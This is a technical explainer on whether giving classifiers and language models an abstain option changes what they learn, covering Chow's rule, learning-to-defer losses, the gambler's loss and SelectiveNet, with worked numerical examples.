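# Forced choice and the abstain option: does letting a model decline to answer change what it learns?

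## What is a forced choice, and what could learning to abstain mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a digit classifier takes an image and returns one of ten digits. A language model taking a multiple-choice test similarly picks one of four letters. Both are forced choices, because every permitted output is a substantive answer and the program must pick one whatever the input is. An abstain option is any output that declines to give a substantive answer, such as a reject label, a class for unknown inputs, a fifth choice on the test, or the words "I don't know". Engineers add one where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, for instance when a diagnostic program can pass a difficult scan to a doctor.

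The option's effect on the model is less obvious. It may be very small, since the model already computes some measure of confidence in its best answer and could simply abstain when that number falls below a cut-off. Or learning to abstain could teach the model some new property of inputs that its confidence in the answers does not contain. The arithmetic of an ordinary classifier shows why someone might suspect the second possibility.

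### What softmax throws away

A neural classifier ends by computing one raw score for each class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another input with logits −8, −9 and −10 gives the same probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies each exponential and the total by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If a very low logit means weak evidence for a class, then the second input has weak evidence for every class, but a forced choice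 can't show this.

Adding a fourth output with its logit fixed at 0 restores the lost information. This output gets a probability of about 0.08 when the other logits are (2, 1, 0), and more than 0.999 when they are (−8, −9, −10). The idea goes back to *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* (Matan, Kiang and colleagues, 1990). According to Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Matan and colleagues added a constant, exp(α), to the softmax denominator and treated it as a "none of the above" output node that training never updates. The example here uses α = 0.

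If L is log Σ exp(l_j), the pooled evidence for all the classes, then this node's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(L − α)), which exceeds one half exactly when L is below α. So the node is also a cut-off, but it applies to L, which can't be recovered from the softmax probabilities.

The node affects the overall level of the logits only if it is present during training. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the right class, which doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount, so the loss doesn't determine their overall level. With the constant in place, low logits on training examples raise the loss, so training pushes them above α. If the node is added after training, its effect depends on whatever level the logits happened to reach.

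That level is often informative anyway. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and showed it a picture of a house number. Its top softmax probability was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a familiar photograph. L (the negative of what they call "energy") was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the photograph. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, a cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones when it used softmax and 33% when it used L. The gain was smaller on AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores above a random unfamiliar one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, but it fell on two of the six sets.

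### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A digit classifier might decline to answer because a scrawl could be either a 4 or a 9, or because the input is a letter K and no digit fits. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, since the two classes may overlap in the available features. Novel inputs are difficult because the training set contained nothing like them. Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that must sort known classes while rejecting inputs from classes never seen in training.

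When an input is ambiguous between two classes, a forced-choice model's output probabilities tend to show it. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun, who also co-wrote the Matan paper, plotted the outputs of a digit network. They could mark off two high-confidence regions for 0 and 1, with a small "rejection" region left over, but 3 and 5 were much harder to separate. A cut-off on the top probability catches ambiguous inputs like these because the two likely classes split the probability between them.

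A cut-off on the softmax score can fail to reject unfamiliar inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on the ten digits and then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the characters got a high softmax score for some digit, so any cut-off strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the real digits. The general reason, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, is that a standard classifier learns how likely each class is given the input, but not how likely the input itself is. They conclude that such a model cannot do novelty rejection at all. That goes too far, because in the house-number result the logits of an ordinary classifier did carry some of the missing information.

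Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of one, can distinguish the two conditions. For each candidate label, it computes the fraction of examples at least as strange as the new input would be under that label. It keeps every label whose fraction exceeds a chosen level ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the labels are 4 and 9. The scrawl might get fractions of 0.40 and 0.35, so both labels stay. The letter might get 0.01 and 0.02, which leaves the set empty. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats the two-label set as an ambiguity rejection and the empty set as a novelty rejection. The method can separate these cases because the fractions, unlike softmax probabilities, do not have to sum to one. An empty set suggests novelty but does not prove it, because a large ε can also produce empty sets for familiar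 inputs.

### Where abstention can enter

The simplest time to add an abstain option is after training. Under the standard rule, given by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, the model returns the class with the highest probability if that probability reaches a threshold t, and otherwise abstains. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) lists other scores that can replace the probability, including the largest logit and L. Using any of these scores involves no retraining, so the network's internals stay the same.

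A designer can also add an abstain output and train it together with the others. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, gives a simple loss for this: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and, say, 0.2 for abstaining, whatever the true class. No training example is labelled "abstain", so the network has to learn from the loss when abstaining has a lower expected loss than guessing. Under this loss, the best policy is to abstain whenever the top class has a probability below 0.8 (Chow's rule, from 1970). If abstaining had a higher loss than a random guess has on average, the option would be pointless. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that joint training may help because the classifier doesn't have to fit examples that it is going to reject, a benefit that a cut-off added after training cannot offer.

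The remaining method is to label some training examples "abstain". A dog-breed classifier might get photographs of cats, or blurred photographs, under that label. Bromley and Denker (1993) described the idea in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Object detectors similarly use one extra class, called background, for everything that is not of interest, and language models can be trained on questions paired with the reply "I don't know". The method has a practical weakness because, as Schuster points out, people are poor at guessing which inputs a machine will find hard.

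Schuster also asks what question an abstention answers. With a cut-off, the classifier first picks a breed, and abstaining answers a second question, "Is that certain enough?" With an extra trained output, abstaining is itself a response to "Which breed is this?" But once the training data include examples labelled "abstain", Schuster argues, abstention becomes one more defined answer, learned exactly as "husky" is learned. On that reading, a model trained this way still makes a forced choice, only from a longer list.

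### The terms of measurement

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may withhold some predictions to lower their error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a classifier paired with a selection function that accepts or rejects each input. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a risk of 0.05. Almost any system can lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison holds coverage equal. This is called "matched coverage".

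Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) plots calibration against coverage, as others plot risk against coverage. A well-calibrated model can still be bad at choosing when to abstain, because a confidence cut-off needs a good ranking of inputs. For example, a model that reports 0.9 on every question and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip.

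A network's features, or representation, are the internal activations from which it computes its outputs. Dhamija and colleagues built their digit network to reduce each image to two numbers, which are the features. The last layer, called the readout, turns those numbers into ten logits.

A probe is a small classifier trained on features to test what information they contain. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of five language models to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a control classifier given only the words of the questions, without a language model, reached 0.87. Much of what the probes found was therefore already present in the wording of the questions.

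A direction is a vector in the space of activations associated with a property. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one by averaging the activations at the last token over one set of prompts, subtracting the average over a contrasting set, and scaling the difference to length one. Steering means adding or subtracting such a vector while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with an abstention vector added answered the greeting "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. Abstention here means declining for lack of knowledge, which is different from safety refusal, where a model declines because a request is harmful.

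Steering a model by editing its internal features shows what the edit can do, which may differ from what the model does unaided. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) raised a feature associated with unknown names in Google's Gemma model, using 400 questions about such names. Abstention clearly increased only when the feature was raised beyond any value it took when the model ran normally.

### Two accounts and how to tell them apart

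On the threshold account, a model abstains when its confidence in the substantive answers falls below a cut-off. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the clearest version in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. A model forms an answer together with a confidence, and a second stage compares that confidence with a threshold. To test this, they gave four language models 1,000 four-option questions as a forced choice and recorded the confidence in each chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The forced-choice confidence predicted which questions each model would abstain on, with effects about ten times as large as those of rival explanations such as the question's topic. The models' verbal ratings of their own certainty also predicted abstention independently, which fits the account less neatly, although those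 ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On the separate-concept account, abstaining relies on learned features that confidence in the answers does not contain. Wagner compared the two. In a small Gemma model, answer confidence averaged 0.77 in standardised units on questions it got right, −0.23 on questions it got wrong and −0.05 on questions with no answer, so confidence did not separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 on the same groups. The gap was smaller on real user questions, some of which rested on false premises. There, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 AUROC, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for classifiers trained on output confidence and 0.59 for the words alone. The models' features therefore contain information that their confidence lacks, though a probe cannot show that the models use it when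 they abstain.

The accounts differ on four points that experiments can reach.

| Question | Threshold account | Separate-concept account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstain output rank inputs better than the class scores do? | No, it repeats their ranking | Yes, at matched coverage |
| Does it respond to inputs on which class confidence is high? | No | Yes, if they are unfamiliar or unanswerable |
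| Can an intervention alter it while confidence stays fixed? | Only by moving the cut-off | Yes, and it can change which inputs the model declines |
| Does training change the features or only the readout? | Only the readout has to change | Training builds or sharpens features for abstaining |

All of these tests are less conclusive than the table makes them look. The fixed node of Matan and colleagues can outperform the top softmax probability, and it can respond to an input on which that probability is 0.99. Yet it has no features of its own and only reads the same class logits in a different way. Beating softmax is therefore weak evidence for a separate concept. To show that there is a separate concept, the abstain output has to beat the best score that can be computed from the class logits.

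Interventions can be ambiguous in a similar way. A stricter threshold raises abstention without changing confidence, so a change in how often a model abstains is consistent with both accounts. A change in which inputs it declines, at equal coverage and equal confidence, would be harder for the threshold account to explain. Kumaran and colleagues steered a model and attribute most of the effect to shifts in confidence and little to a change of policy. But they built their steering vector from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. Steering along that vector may change both confidence and policy, so it is poorly suited to separating them.

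Changes in the features are the hardest to interpret. Joint training could change a network's features simply because the classifier no longer has to fit the examples it rejects, even if abstaining is still a cut-off. Conversely, a language model may already have features for unanswerable questions from its original training, so abstention training only has to connect them to an output.

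## What should an abstain output learn in theory?

With unlimited data and capacity, a model reaches the lowest possible expected loss at every input. For the common abstention losses, we can calculate this optimum by hand and see what the abstain output would contain if training went perfectly. Anything more in a real abstain output must come from imperfect training or the choice of training examples.

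### Chow's rule

Let p_y be the true probability of class y for a given input, and let p_max be the largest of these. Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Answering with the most likely class has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, and any other answer costs at least as much. Abstaining costs c for certain. So the best policy answers when 1 − p_max is less than c, that is, when

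p_max > 1 − c

and abstains otherwise. This is the general form of Chow's rule. If c is 0.3, the model should answer only when its best class has a probability above 0.7. With two classes the rule becomes a band, as Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021), in *RISAN*, write it: answer "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, answer "negative" when it is below c, and abstain in between.

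The rule uses only the identity of the top class and whether its probability exceeds 1 − c, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore train one yes-or-no classifier per class to detect whether that class's probability, p_y, is above 1 − c, and the model abstains when all of them return "no". Such a model can abstain perfectly without having any graded confidence.

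Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. In practice they are estimates, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimates had large errors. A flawed classifier should abstain based on the true probability of the class it picked, which may differ from the probability it outputs. *Know When to Abstain* reaches the same conclusion from the theory of hypothesis tests. It shows that the best score is how common an input is among the classifier's right answers divided by how common it is among the wrong ones. Any increasing function of that ratio ranks inputs equally well, and the true probability of the chosen class is one such function.

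*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the best abstention policy for models scored by cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Expected cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the true probabilities, which no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The best policy abstains when this divergence exceeds a threshold that varies from input to input. An abstain signal can therefore add useful information to the model's own confidence, but only where the model's probabilities are wrong.

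### An abstain output trained with cross-entropy

Chow's costs jump between 0, c and 1, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. Researchers train on a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss, and call it consistent if minimising it also yields the best policy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that one such loss is consistent for any number of classes. The model gets one extra logit, and the softmax runs over all the outputs including the new one. If f_y is the output for the right class, the loss with a constant cost of abstaining is

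loss = −log f_y − (1 − c) log f_abstain

The second term looks odd because it rewards abstaining on every example, even easy ones. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) show where it comes from in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*. The loss has a penalty of 1 if the model's output is not the right class, plus a penalty of 1 − c if its output is not "abstain", minus a constant 1 − c. The total is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and 1 − (1 − c) = c for abstaining, exactly as in Chow's problem. The subtracted constant doesn't affect training. Replacing each of the two penalties with a log loss gives the formula above.

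To find the optimum, average the loss over the possible labels of one input:

expected loss = −Σ p_y log f_y − (1 − c) log f_abstain

This is a cross-entropy with weights p_1, p_2 and so on for the classes and 1 − c for abstaining. The weights add up to 2 − c. A sum of this kind is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights, so

f_y = p_y / (2 − c)  and  f_abstain = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

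When c = 0.3, the abstain output is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. An input with class probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) gets class outputs of 0.47, 0.09 and 0.03, so the top class output exceeds the abstain output and the model answers. For an input with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the top class output is 0.35, so the model abstains. The top class and abstain outputs are equal when p_max = 0.7, which is Chow's threshold.

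The abstain output is 0.41 in both cases and on every other input. Only the class outputs change. Since the abstain output is always 1 − c times the sum of the class outputs, its logit must equal L + log(1 − c), where L is the pooled evidence for all the classes. For c = 0.3, the logit is always 0.36 below L. An ideally trained abstain logit therefore rises and falls with L, which keeps the abstain output constant, whereas the fixed node of Matan and colleagues has the same logit as L varies. In the ideal case, f_abstain alone can't measure uncertainty because it is the same for every input. The useful quantity is the gap between f_abstain and the largest class output.

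Mozannar and Sontag designed their loss for learning to defer, a wider problem in which abstaining passes the input to an expert who may also be wrong. The weight 1 − c becomes 1 on training examples that the expert gets right and 0 on the others. If a is the expert's chance of being right on an input, the optimum is f_y = p_y/(1 + a) and f_abstain = a/(1 + a), and the model defers when a is at least p_max. Abstaining with a constant c is the special case in which the expert is right with probability 1 − c on every input. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from this loss.

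With a real expert the abstain output does vary, and it contains a, which the class probabilities lack. It can learn a because the training data include the expert's answers as a second set of labels. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that ambiguity alone is a poor reason to defer, since deferring helps only where the expert does better. In one experiment in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the second model was a specialist in dogs. A learned rule could defer only the dog images, which a cut-off on the first model's confidence cannot pick out.

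### The gambler's loss

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derived a different loss from betting. A gambler divides one unit of money among m horses and may keep some in reserve. A bet on the winner pays o times the stake, and the reserve keeps its value. If horse y wins, the gambler ends up with o·f_y + f_abstain, where f_abstain is the reserve. Maximising the expected logarithm of that wealth is the same as minimising

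loss = −log(f_y + f_abstain / o)

They prove that the gambler has a real choice about how much to keep in reserve only when the payoff is between 1 and m. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should keep everything. Above m, spreading the money evenly over all the horses guarantees a profit, so the gambler should keep nothing in reserve.

Suppose o is between 1 and 2, and start with everything in reserve. Moving a small amount onto class i raises the expected logarithm only if o·p_i is greater than 1. So when p_max is at most 1/o, the ideal model abstains fully, with f_abstain = 1. When p_max is higher, it bets on the top class until a further bet gains nothing over the reserve, which happens at

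f_max = (o·p_max − 1) / (o − 1)  and  f_abstain = o(1 − p_max) / (o − 1)

All the other classes get zero. For class probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a payoff of 2, the outputs are (0.4, 0, 0) for the classes and 0.6 for abstaining. To check this, we can compute the gain from betting slightly more on each class, which is p_i/(f_i + f_abstain/o). This is 0.7/0.7 = 1 for the first class, 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the second and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for the third. The gain from adding to the reserve, which is the abstain output, is the sum of these divided by o, or 1. Moving money from the first class or the reserve would not help, because their gains are equal and those of the other two classes are smaller.

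In this example the model is 70% sure and still puts more on abstaining than on its answer. Whether it should answer depends on how the designer reads the outputs. If the largest output wins, the model answers only when p_max is above 0.75. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule of answering when o·f_max exceeds f_abstain, which lowers the threshold to two thirds. Liu, Wang and colleagues set a cut-off on f_abstain, using validation data to get the coverage they wanted. All three rules amount to a cut-off on p_max, because f_abstain falls as p_max rises above 1/o. When p_max is below 1/o, f_abstain is always 1, so it can't be used to rank those inputs.

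When o exceeds 2, the model may also bet on the second most likely class. If it bets on k classes with a total probability of P, the reserve is o(1 − P)/(o − k). With o = 2.6, the input above gets class outputs of about (0.53, 0.03, 0) and an abstain output of 0.43. An input with probabilities (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) gets an abstain output of 0.46, because its second class is too unlikely to bet on. The model would decline this input first, although its best answer is more likely to be right. The ideal abstain output therefore no longer gives the same ranking as p_max. This is not evidence for a separate concept, because the output is still computed from the class probabilities and its ranking is worse than Chow's.

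Liu, Wang and colleagues used payoffs like these in their best single models: 2.6 on photographs of house numbers, 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on pictures of cats and dogs. With two classes and a payoff of 2, keeping a reserve is worth exactly as much as betting half of it on each class, so the optimum leaves f_abstain undetermined. Any useful signal in the cats-and-dogs model's f_abstain must have come from something other than that optimum.

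### Why different features need another cause

In both results, the best outputs, including the abstain output, depend on the input only through its class probabilities. This holds for any loss computed from the outputs and an ordinary class label, because the expected loss at an input is the sum over classes of p_y times the loss when the label is y. Adding an abstain option to a perfect forced-choice classifier would therefore require a new readout but no new features.

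Real models differ from this ideal in four ways that could change their features. They may lack the capacity to represent the true probabilities, they have limited data, their optimisation may not reach the optimum, and their training set may include examples that belong to no class. The argument also covers only inputs that occur in training. If a digit classifier is never trained on the letter K, the loss doesn't constrain its outputs for that letter, so the abstain output may or may not respond to it.

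*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) bounds how much a selective classifier could gain by comparing it with one that ranks all its correct answers above its wrong ones. If such an ideal classifier is right on 90% of inputs, it makes no errors until it answers more than 90% of them. The shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of three terms: noise in the labels of the accepted inputs, the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and errors in ranking. Training with an abstain option can reduce the second and third terms but not the first.

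Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal abstain score follows from the class probabilities and can be found without training the network. They write that the real benefit is a "qualitatively different and better hidden representation". Their evidence is two t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features in two dimensions, for networks trained on handwritten digits. Six of the clusters run into each other in the ordinary network's plot, while the clusters in the gambler's plot are clearly separate. The plots are weak evidence, because t-SNE distorts distances and no experiment tested whether the separation was what improved abstention.

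The way they trained the network makes the claim harder to assess. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the gambler's loss from the start ended up abstaining on everything when the payoff was below 6.3. An untrained network on ten classes can do little better than assign each a probability of 0.1, and at that point abstaining completely is the best policy for any payoff below 10. Once the class outputs are near zero, learning stalls because the gradient on the right class's logit is proportional to that class's output, f_y. In ordinary cross-entropy, that gradient is strongest when f_y is small. They therefore trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then switched to the gambler's loss. As a result, the CIFAR-10 model with a payoff of 2.2 first learned its features under forced choice, and the gambler's loss could only modify them.

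### Getting the class probabilities back

An abstain option can also affect calibration, since the class outputs no longer sum to one. With the cross-entropy version, dividing each class output by 1 − f_abstain undoes this and gives back p_y, so the 0.47 in the earlier example becomes 0.47/0.59 = 0.8.

The gambler's loss keeps less information about the class probabilities. For payoffs up to 2, f_max + f_abstain/o equals p_max, as in 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. But the second and third classes both have outputs of zero, so their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 cannot be recovered. When p_max is below 1/o, it cannot be recovered either. Some of the losses that Charoenphakdee and colleagues allow give no class probabilities at all. An ideal model trained to abstain can therefore have outputs that are less informative about the answers than those of an ideal forced-choice model.

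With deferral, we also need to recover the expert's accuracy a, which at the optimum above equals f_abstain/(1 − f_abstain). Verma and Nalisnick (2022) noticed a flaw in this estimate in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. The ideal abstain output for an expert who is always right is one half, but a softmax output can go up to 1, and any value above one half gives an estimated accuracy above 100%.

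They tested how often this happens with a simulated expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The ideal abstain output for this expert never exceeds 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, but the trained model's abstain output was above 0.5 on 39.4% of test images. After they capped the impossible estimates at 1, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed accuracy) was 7.58%. Their alternative gives each output its own yes-or-no classifier, so the abstain output directly estimates the expert's accuracy, a, and can't exceed 1. Its calibration error was 3.01%, but its class outputs need not sum to one.

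Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax, but *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the cause is symmetry. The original loss treats the abstain output as interchangeable with the classes. But the class probabilities must sum to one, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. The paper proves that every symmetric loss of this form has the same problem, with or without a softmax.

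Their own version applies the softmax to the classes alone. The abstain output is the exponential of the abstain logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials except that of the largest class logit. With class logits of 2, 1 and 0 and an abstain logit of 1, the class probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before, and the abstain output is 2.72/(2.72 + 1 + 2.72) = 0.42. If the abstain logit rises to 2, equal to the top class logit, the abstain output rises to 0.67, equal to the top class probability. Comparing these two outputs therefore still gives the right choice between answering and deferring, and no output can exceed 1.

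On CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), with an expert who was 75% accurate on 60 of the classes, this reduced the calibration error from 18.7% to 5.6%. The classifier also labeled 93% of the images itself instead of 60%, and the system's overall error fell slightly, from 24.1% to 22.5%. So the classifier trained with the symmetric loss had been deferring many images for no benefit.

The flaw matters less when the penalty for abstaining is constant, because the model doesn't have to estimate an expert's accuracy and the right value of the abstain output is known in advance.

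### Separate predictors and rejectors

Everything so far assumes a model that can represent any function. With a limited model, it can matter whether abstaining is one more output alongside the classes or a separate function. In the second design, a predictor picks the class and a rejector decides whether to use the prediction.

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives an example with two classes and points spread evenly over a disc. A straight line cuts the disc in two. On one side, the labels are random, with each class equally likely. On the other, a second straight line separates the classes perfectly. If the predictor and the rejector are both linear, the problem is easy because the rejector learns the first line and the predictor learns the second.

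The model could instead use three linear scores, one for each class and one for abstaining. If the class scores are f and −f, the model abstains wherever the abstain score exceeds |f|. That region is a wedge between two lines, but the correct region is everything on one side of a single line. To match it, the abstain score would have to equal the largest class score minus the rejector, which is not linear.

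The example is less damaging than it looks, because it requires all the linear functions to have weights of length one. Without that limit, multiplying the abstain score by a large number widens the wedge until it nearly fills the correct region. Neural networks can scale their logits freely, so they can widen the wedge in the same way.

In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the abstain option changes the predictor itself. The data contain two groups, and the predictor must be a single straight boundary. No straight boundary can classify the larger group perfectly, but an expert can. A predictor trained with forced choice to reduce average error over both groups is likely to fit neither. When the predictor and rejector are trained together, the rejector sends the larger group to the expert and the predictor fits the smaller group. This result depends on the predictor's limited capacity,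 since a predictor that could represent any boundary would not have to sacrifice accuracy on either group.

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) warns that this specialisation may leave the predictor with a high error on the inputs it defers, which can be a large part of the data. It proposes adding an ordinary cross-entropy term over the classes alone, so that the deferred inputs still provide training signal.

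Consistency gives no protection in these cases because, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) explains, it is a guarantee about the best of all possible functions, whereas a real model has to choose from a restricted set. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising the cross-entropy deferral loss or its early extensions within a restricted set may not find a flawless predictor and rejector, even if the set contains them.

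Mao, Mohri and Zhong trained a predictor with an ordinary loss, froze it, and then trained a rejector. On three image datasets, this consistently beat the losses that use an extra abstain output, while training the predictor and rejector together only matched those losses. The frozen predictor learned under a forced choice, so the abstain option cannot have produced the better results by improving the predictor's features.

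### How an abstain term can weaken the classifier

According to recent theory, abstention can change a classifier by shrinking the gaps between its class targets, a mechanism that doesn't involve a concept of abstaining. In the cross-entropy version, the class targets are p_y divided by 2 − c. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap between their targets shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12 when c is 0.3. The classes stay in the same order, but a smaller gap is harder to learn from limited data.

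One abstain output can at most halve the gap, but several experts can shrink it much further. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that the gap is divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies, so eight experts who are each right 80% of the time reduce it to 0.03. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and added experts in different dog breeds one at a time. Each new expert made the pool strictly better, yet the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell.

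A fee for consulting an expert causes a related problem even with one expert. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each output has a weight equal to the highest cost on that example minus its own cost. Suppose the expert is wrong and the fee is 0.1, so deferring has a cost of 1.1. The right class then has a weight of 1.1 and each wrong class has a weight of 0.1, so with 100 classes the wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9. The constant-cost loss avoids this because a wrong answer has the highest cost, which gives the wrong classes a weight of zero.

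Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, measured how much training with deferral lowers a classifier's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. A classifier trained alone was right on about 91% of images. Under the cross-entropy deferral loss, the classifier's accuracy was 90% with eight experts and 87% with 32. Under the asymmetric loss of Cao and colleagues, it was 83% with eight experts and 68% with 32, even though that loss recovers exactly the right probabilities at its optimum. The abstain outputs in that loss have the class logits in their denominators, so every error about an expert also produces a gradient on the class logits.

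Their alternative uses a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, with no shared denominator. The gradient on each class logit is then the same as in an ordinary classifier, and the deferral task can influence the classifier only through shared features. With this loss, the classifier stayed at 91% regardless of the number of experts.

This design lets us measure how much the shared features contribute. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a model with shared features was right on about 95.9% of images, compared with 95.5% for one with separate networks for classifying and deferring. Switching from the cross-entropy deferral loss to the separated one raised accuracy more, by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points, even when the two tasks shared no features. In these experiments, most of the difference between abstention methods came from how the loss distributed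 its gradients. Learning from the experts' answers as well as the class labels also contributed to the small gain from sharing, and ordinary labelled data do not include such answers.

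## Does an abstain output know more than the class scores?

Real networks fall short of the theoretical optimum, so their abstain outputs might catch errors that the class scores miss. If so, using the abstain output to choose which inputs to decline should give a lower error rate than using a cut-off on the top class probability, when both methods decline the same share of inputs. Papers from 2019 and 2020 reported lower error rates, but they compared differently trained networks. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) compared both scores within the same networks, and the class scores usually gave the lower error rate.

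### How SelectiveNet chooses its training examples

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) introduces a network with three heads, which are small output modules that read the same features. The prediction head picks a class. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if g is high enough. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but is used only in training.

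The loss for the prediction and selection heads is

loss = Σ g_i ℓ_i / Σ g_i + λ · max(0, target coverage − average g)²

where ℓ_i is the prediction head's cross-entropy on example i. The fraction is an average loss weighted by g, so an example with a g of 0.1 has a ninth of the influence on the prediction head that an example with a g of 0.9 has. Differentiating the fraction with respect to g_i gives (ℓ_i − weighted average) / Σ g. Training therefore lowers g on examples with an above-average loss and raises it on the others. The penalty, with λ set to 32, stops the network from keeping only a handful of easy examples.

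This creates a feedback loop. Once g is low on an example, the prediction head stops learning from it, so its loss stays high and g stays low. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the network could settle on the wrong subset before it has learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss, which makes up half of the total, counts every example equally. The shared features therefore still learn from examples with low g.

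They justify the design by comparing it to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten, where a student who studies only the five easiest topics should beat one who studies all ten. Their results on CIFAR-10 support this only partly. They trained a separate network for each target coverage and then moved its cut-off on g to reach other coverages. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. But at 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a slightly lower error rate than the one trained for 80% (0.79% compared with 0.86%).

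Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, point out that SelectiveNet never abstains during training, because g only reweights the examples. Their version randomly answers or abstains on each example, answering with probability g. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 of ImageNet's classes, this reduced the error at 80% coverage from 7.4% to 6.7%. Accuracy at full coverage hardly changed, at 86.2% compared with 86.1%.

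### How Self-Adaptive Training lets go of hard examples

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, used an extra logit for abstaining and changed the training targets instead of the example weights. Each example has a target t for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After a warm-up period, t moves a tenth of the way towards the network's current probability for that class in every epoch. The rest of the target goes to abstaining:

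loss = −t log f_y − (1 − t) log f_abstain

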